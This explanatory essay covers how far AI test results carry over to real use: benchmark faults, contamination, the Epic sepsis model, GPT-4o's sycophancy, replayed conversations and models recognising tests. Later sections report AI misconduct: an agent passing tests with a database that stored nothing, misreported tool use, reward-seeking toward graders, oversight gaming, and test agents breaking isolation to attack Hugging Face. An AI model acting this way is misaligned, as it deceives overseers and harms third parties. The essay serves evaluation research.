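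Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million, and the worst has a risk of 1 in 10,000. As powers of ten, these risks are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The straight line implies that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
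| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The developer could then add safeguards before release, although the test itself may not have produced a single harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the worst query in larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes and models.

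The other forecasts could be very wrong. The average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50, though the forecast and actual probabilities were mostly both small. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

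The method also worked in a different kind of test. Jones and colleagues gave a model various instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power or help it avoid shutdown. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

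This research weakens the second premise, because a test without failures can reveal more than an upper limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had explained why engineers can't test software the way they test a bridge, by loading it more heavily than traffic ever will. Software failures come from unusual combinations of events, so testers have no single stress to increase. Elicitation probabilities give testers of language models a partial substitute for overloading, because they show how close each query came to causing a failure.

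The forecasts still depend on strong assumptions. They assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, but real attackers change their methods when one fails. They also assume that the ten highest scores are typical of the extreme cases, so the method will miss a danger that arises only from a kind of query absent from the sample. Testers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than 1,000 times beyond the size of their test, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go a million times beyond it. A tester would have to repeat an agent's whole fifty-step task many times to estimate the risk of a single request.

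## Whether test results carry over to real use

The calculations in the previous section assume that the tasks in a test resemble the tasks in use, and that whoever scores the results can recognise a failure. If either assumption is wrong, running more trials gives a more precise estimate of something other than reliability in use.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that a system can pass every test before release and still behave unacceptably in use. A test compares the system's behaviour with written requirements, under conditions the tester assumed. The requirements leave out some of what people want, and the real conditions differ from the assumed ones and keep changing.

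Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about software that AI agents produce, but their argument applies equally well to the agents themselves. They make an exception for narrow tasks, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where an engineer can check every possible sum. Even then, a perfect result shows only that the sums are correct, and the circuit might still fail when it gets hot.

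### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem early because nobody can observe a personality directly to check the result of a personality test. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

Validity, meaning whether a test's results carry over to real use, is a property of the test, while robustness is a property of the system. Suppose an airline tests its refund agent with multiple-choice questions about refund policy. The agent may get the same score however the airline words the questions, which makes it robust to wording. But the job consists of talking to customers and changing records, and the exam includes neither, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent can do the job. Rewording the questions, as in the robustness tests described earlier, can't make the exam valid, because every version still leaves out that work.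 A realistic trial with confused customers and outdated records could be a valid test even if the agent does badly in it.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published up to 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its designers chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the results.

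| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were trying to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models | 16.0% |
| Took all their tasks from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | less than 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas that people define in different ways, such as "harmlessness". Data chosen for convenience can also distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. Contestants in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, aren't allowed to use calculators, so its questions contain numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that borrows these questions doesn't test whether a model can handle harder numbers.

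The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside the conferences, and when two experts examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A benchmark may also be valid even if its designers never gave evidence for it, but someone using it to choose a system has no way of knowing whether it is.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked solutions

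Even a well-chosen task gives unreliable results if its answer key is wrong. As mentioned earlier, 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were faulty. GPT-4o's success rate of 35% on the full set amounts to between 17 and 18 successes. Its success rate on the 26 sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all the successes were on faulty tasks, to about 67%, if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the published score doesn't rule out either.

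OpenAI had tried to prevent such errors in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of programming problems. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

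Many of the tests were too strict. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features the description omitted.

The audit covered only problems that o3 found difficult, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, 82 of the 500 would be faulty. A programmer who solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, barely above the best model's score. To score much higher, a model would have to meet the faulty tests' requirements through guesswork or prior exposure to them.

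Some models had already learned parts of the test through contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly linked the parameter to version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

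Strict tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so a score can look plausible even when both problems are present. OpenAI's audit doesn't establish how much of any model's score came from memory, but the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark because of what it found. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The database that stored nothing

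A benchmark can omit something essential even if its answers are correct and no model has seen them. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark had generated them from a predictable pattern, so the agent's program kept only the pattern's starting point and recalculated each value when needed.

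Krentsel and colleagues see two separate problems here. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that a database must keep whatever its users put in it. The model gap is the difference between the tester's assumptions about conditions of use (the "model", which is not an AI model) and the real conditions. Real users store names, prices and messages, which no program can recalculate from a pattern.

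The test values were predictable, and there was no written requirement. Unpredictable values would have made this trick fail, but the requirement would still have been missing. Adding the requirement alone would not have enabled the tests to detect a breach.

An evaluation gap arises when people have written down a requirement but the tests don't check it properly. Developers can in principle close this gap, for example by proving mathematically that a program meets its requirements. But a proof can't establish that the requirements are complete or that the assumed conditions are realistic. For those questions, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) relies on human approval of the requirements and evidence from actual use.

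A human programmer would have known that a database has to store data, so better models might avoid this mistake. But people often don't know what they want until they see the result. In another example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company's agent pays out its first four-figure refund before the company realises that a person should approve large refunds. Even an agent that understood its instructions perfectly could not have followed that rule, because the company had not yet thought of it.

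The argument rules out certainty for most uses, but it doesn't establish how large the gaps are. Software written by people has the same gaps, as do companies' instructions to new employees. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) notes that test engineers have dealt with them for decades. For example, a manufacturer can't rely on trained nurses alone to test a medical device that patients will operate themselves. AI agents make the gaps more dangerous because they can try thousands of solutions against the same tests and so are more likely to find one that exploits an omission.

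### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can score the same on a sound test and still behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

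Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect pneumonia from two facts about each patient. The first, x, is 1 if an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung and 0 if it doesn't. The second, y, is 1 if staff took the X-ray with a portable machine and 0 if they didn't. The program calculates

risk = ax + by

and training sets the numbers a and b. At this hospital, staff happen to use the portable machine for exactly those patients who have a shadow, so x and y are always equal. Any a and b that add up to 1 then give the same risk for every patient. One version of the program might use only the shadow (a = 1, b = 0) and another only the machine (a = 0, b = 1). No test on this hospital's patients can distinguish them. At a second hospital, where staff use the portable machine for everyone, the first version still works and the second gives every patient the maximum risk.

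D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from an ordinary mismatch between training and use. In one case of ordinary mismatch, a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any program trained to maximize accuracy on those images would have learned to use them. In the pneumonia example, by contrast, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either version, and the random numbers at the start of training may decide which one the hospital gets.

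To see how common this is, they trained models several times, changing only details such as the random starting numbers. They did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In every field they found models that were about equally good on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which examine how a model behaves under particular conditions. A stress test might compare results for different groups of patients, use images from a new camera, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

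Stress tests can reveal the difference between two such models, but only under conditions that someone thought to test. The study also used single-task models, which are much cheaper to train than leading language models. Developers can't afford to train dozens of copies of a leading language model to find out how much its behaviour depends on chance. Anyone who replaces one language model with another that has the same benchmark score should therefore test the new model on their own work.

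### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, released a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. It reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't.

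Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
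| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It added even less to what the doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged (7% of all patients with sepsis) had not received antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference from Epic's figures in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospitals' bills and dated the start of each case from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Singh says, Epic trained the model to detect cases doctors had noticed, at the moment they noticed them. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition. But hospitals wanted a warning before their doctors suspected sepsis, and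 Epic's test didn't measure whether the model could provide one.

A later study of 77,000 patients tested this explanation directly. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how the result depended on which of the model's scores the researchers counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Throughout the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
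| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last score is barely better than chance. The model seems to have relied heavily on tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model had an AUROC of 0.65 at one health system and 0.84 at another, even though the researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how their staff work, so even a valid test at one hospital may be a poor guide to how the model will perform at another.

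Epic released a second version in 2022. It addressed many of the criticisms, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Epic's internal tests predicted later results better than they had for the first version. Epic found an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the 2026 study found 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The range fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised the sepsis.

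The new model still raises many false alarms. When alerts were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

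### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

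The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users who received it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured it. This was therefore an evaluation gap, not a requirement gap.

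The user trial failed for a different reason. Its conditions were about as realistic as possible, since real people were asking real questions. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger or more realistic trial would only have confirmed that the update was popular.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

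OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over behaviour problems, including hallucination and unreliability, even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It is hard to judge from one case how much weight those impressions deserve, because the company doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

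### Replacing the test questions

Test designers can guard against contamination by using new questions. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private, and a program can also generate new ones for each test.

But new questions can have the same faults as the old ones. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months of the benchmark's introduction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those were probably easy to pass, because their tests accepted incomplete repairs.

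OpenAI found many of these faults with the help of AI agents, which read the tasks, ran the tests and examined failed attempts. Better models may make benchmarks easier to check. But neither better checking nor new questions would help when a requirement was never written down. For example, the database that stored nothing would have passed any new test whose values followed the same pattern.

### Replaying real conversations

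Developers can test a new model on what people have already asked instead of inventing questions. The Longterm Wiki dates OpenAI's first evaluations of this kind to December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a fuller version from the same company. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then examines the replies, first to find unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and then to count instances of known kinds. OpenAI uses the counts as forecasts, which it can compare with what happens after release.

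They tested the forecasts on four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. In the 13 such cases where a comparison was possible, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 12 times. OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right 7 times.

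Forecasting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software in the simulation and in ChatGPT, which is a model gap of the kind the method was meant to close. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

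The method works best for misbehaviour that is fairly common and occurs in conversations people already have. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their search for unfamiliar misbehaviour would have caught it before release. The search might also have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was widespread in ordinary conversations, but only if the examining model had flagged flattery as a fault.

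Like any test of limited size, replaying old conversations is likely to miss rare failures. It also can't show what people will do with an ability that earlier models lacked, or how a conversation will develop over several more replies.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and databases that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. In a trial with OpenAI's internal programming work, they gave this model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and examples of past responses. A third model, shown a real record and a simulated one, did no better than chance at picking the real one.

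Most companies don't have millions of conversations to replay. Outside researchers can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. An airline could replay its customers' past requests, but it would need to rebuild its booking records as they were when each request arrived.

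### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

Since no test before release can cover everything, Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing a system in stages. The developer starts with simulations, then moves to shadow deployment, in which the new version receives copies of real requests but users see only the old version's answers. A small group of users then gets the new version, and the developer gradually adds more users as long as nothing goes wrong.

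A shadow deployment can show that real requests differ from those in the tests, without affecting anyone. It can't show how people would respond to the new system's answers, and it is of limited use for an agent that must change real records to continue its work. Releasing the system to a small group can show how people respond and how such an agent behaves, but the group's members bear any harm. Many developers begin with their own staff. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

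As with driverless cars, each stage helps only if someone notices the failures. The database's failure would have been easy to notice, because a short program could save a value, request it again and compare the two. It would have raised an alarm as soon as real data arrived, and with a gradual release only a few users would have lost data. GPT-4o's sycophancy was recognised about two days after full release. The earlier trial had missed it because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. Some harms, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, take longer to develop than any trial is likely to last.

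Incident reports come after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. They can protect other users, especially if developers turn each incident into a test, but they depend on someone connecting the harm to the system. When Epic's sepsis model failed to raise an alert and a doctor also missed the sepsis, the doctor had no particular reason to blame the software. Only a study of tens of thousands of hospital stays, published about three years after the model's release, showed how many cases it missed.

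A hospital can do such a study before the model raises any alerts by letting it calculate scores in the background for a few months, then comparing them with the patients' later diagnoses. The four health systems in the 2026 study ran Epic's original model this way after switching to the new one. For the comparison to be valid, the hospital has to define sepsis independently of its doctors' suspicions and count only the scores from before the doctors acted.

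## Systems that can tell when they are being tested

A realistic, well-scored test can still mislead if the system behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise one evaluation awareness. The argument that this ability undermines test results has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can distinguish tests from real use.
2. Its behaviour depends on which of the two it takes the situation to be.
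3. Evaluators can't remove every cue that gives a test away.
4. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

Epic could have found the weakness in its sepsis model by using records from more hospitals and a better definition of sepsis. But extra data doesn't help when a system changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. Suppose an airline's refund agent always checks the customer's identity when it recognises a test, but skips the check for 1 in 20 real customers. It would pass 30,000 recognisable tests in a row, and by the rule of three the airline would wrongly conclude that the agent skips the check less than once in 10,000 requests. Another 30,000 such tests would make the airline more confident in that conclusion.

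Recognition is rarely so complete. Let q be the share of tests that the agent takes for tests, and r the share of real requests that it mistakes for tests. Let f_T be its failure rate when it takes the situation for a test, and f_R its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. Then

failure rate in tests = q × f_T + (1 − q) × f_R

failure rate in use = r × f_T + (1 − r) × f_R

and subtracting the first from the second gives

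use − tests = (q − r) × (f_R − f_T)

If the agent recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 20% of real requests for tests, and fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 6% of the time when it doesn't, it will fail 1.5% of tests and 5% of real requests. The difference disappears if either bracket is zero. An agent that suspects a test just as often in real use doesn't distort the results, and neither does one that recognises every test and carries on as usual. (The calculation assumes that recognisable requests are no easier or harder than the rest.)

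### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked nine leading models which of 1,000 records of conversations and agent runs, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests. The highest AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent runs.

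*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to 12 models. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and answered questions such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

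These scores probably overstate how well models recognize an ordinary test, where nobody asks them whether they are in one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answered honestly. The mix of records also raised the scores a little. Conversations made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real records, so a program that called every conversation a test and every agent run real would score about 0.6. The style of the model that wrote a record also affected the results, and every judge rated Claude's conversations as more lifelike than those of GPT or Gemini models.

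Models also produce unprompted remarks that they may be being tested. Such remarks appeared in 10 to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) note in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned testing so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its results and adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

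### Recognising, mentioning and acting

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its behaviour. OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" applies only when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result.

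Heidari and colleagues found that six open-weight models recognised tests far more often than they said so. The researchers could distinguish tests from real conversations using the models' internal states, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But in a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the internal signal barely helped predict which answers did.

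Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore underestimates how often it recognizes a test, and the count may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than its predecessor could, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at this kind of control.

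### Changing what the model takes the situation to be

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping everything else the same. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, began with a simpler comparison. They ran 55 harmful requests 500 times each on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, choosing requests that often made it mention testing.

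| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65% | 35% |
| A test of its abilities | 10% | 43% |
| A test of both abilities and safety | 7% | 54% |
| A test of something unspecified | 4% | 77% |
| A test of its safety | 11% | 80% |

This correlation may not be causal, since an especially alarming request could prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took runs with no mention of a test, replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a sentence about being tested, and let the model continue 50 times. In their main comparison, refusals differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the inserted sentence described a test of following complex instructions or a test of the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which sentence produced more refusals, so only the size of the effect is usable.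 The experiment also compared only two kinds of supposed test, so it does not show how refusals differ between a supposed test and supposed real use.

Other researchers have altered models' internal states directly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, made open-weight models more or less aware of tests and measured the effect on safety. They warn that test awareness can increase or reduce safety, because a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the consequences appear unreal. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and showed more misaligned behaviour, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

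But an intervention that suppresses awareness may also weaken a model's tendency to refuse. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons that showed unusual activity when models wrote about being tested. Holding those neurons at their usual level cut the share of runs that mentioned a test from 13–52% to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that never mentioned a test. The missing mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall disappeared when Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. Some of the earlier results may therefore overstate how much behaviour depends on awareness.

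A less invasive approach is to change the prompt. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, a draft study on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 32,000 runs with six models. Whether a label presented the request as a test or as real use predicted changes in refusals better than whether the models mentioned testing in their reasoning.

### Siding with the grader

A model can behave better in tests without having a hidden plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test. Training that rewards a model for meeting people's apparent expectations may make it more sensitive to who is judging it.

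Reinforcement learning could have this effect on a large scale. It strengthens whatever behaviour a grader, usually a program or another model, scores highly. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards, and these look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by making the grader and the developer disagree. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented research papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy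 read the reverse. Their measure is

grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them)

If the first copy writes list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if neither preference affects the model's code, and negative if the code matches the leadership's preference more often than the grader's.

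The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had deliberately trained to cheat its grader. Its gap was 33 points before that training and 86 after.

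The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. The documents had described graders as rewarding either honesty or task completion, and this strongly affected whether the late version of o3 kept its promise. It affected the early version much less.

A high score from a model like the late version is evidence that it can work out what the grader rewards. The score is good evidence of how the model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when nobody is grading it, or when the grader rewards something else. More training against dishonesty might not help, because the model could learn only that this grader penalises dishonesty. However, OpenAI never released these versions, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the tendency remains after safety training.

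METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and some of their beliefs about the scoring were wrong.

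These agents detected that they were in a test and behaved worse because of it. In the formula above, f_T can be higher than f_R, so a test can also make a system look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary work. But an attack on another company during a test does real damage, even if the agents would not have attacked anyone outside the test. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

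In response to the incident, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. It is unclear how much of this large improvement will carry over to real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, points out that in one such test, which offered the model a forbidden shortcut, Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Astra may have learned to respect limits or to recognise this sort of trap, and either would produce a score of 0%.

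### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make tests more like real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Petri, a program in which one model tests another by playing the user and the tools. The testing model drafted four versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft twice and then chose the most realistic result.

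The researchers measured realism by showing the tested model a finished test and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time.

| Model | Chose the ordinary test | Chose the improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

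All four models still picked out most of the tests. For coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model in the same software that real programmers use. This raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but only from 2% to 3% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

Making the tests more realistic caused them to drift away from the behaviour they were supposed to examine, particularly with GPT-5.5. The realistic tests also revealed different failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests but went along with similar harm when it was buried in routine work. Claude Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not, while GPT-5.5 behaved better than in the ordinary tests. Because the requests changed along with their realism, these results don't show how much of the difference came from the models' awareness of being tested.

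A model may still recognize a realistically detailed test if nobody would plausibly ask for the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Replaying real users' requests, as OpenAI does, solves this problem for common requests but not for rare situations.

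Rare situations raise a further difficulty because an agent can have good reason to suspect that they are staged. Suppose one real conversation in a million gives an agent the opportunity to commit a serious fraud. Over a billion conversations, it will have 1,000 real opportunities. If testers stage another 9,000, then 90% of all such situations are tests, and the agent could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the details were. But if it couldn't tell the staged situations from the real ones, it would be just as suspicious in the 1,000 real cases, so q and r would be equal and the test results would carry over. Testers don't need to stop the agent from suspecting a test, as long as they remove the differences between tests and use.

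### Comparing tests with use

Developers can avoid some of these problems by checking whether a model behaves after release as it did in tests. OpenAI, for example, used replayed conversations to forecast changes in misbehaviour, and nearly always predicted the direction of large changes correctly. That would be unlikely if models behaved very differently in the replays than after release, at least for the fairly common kinds of misbehaviour the forecasts covered.

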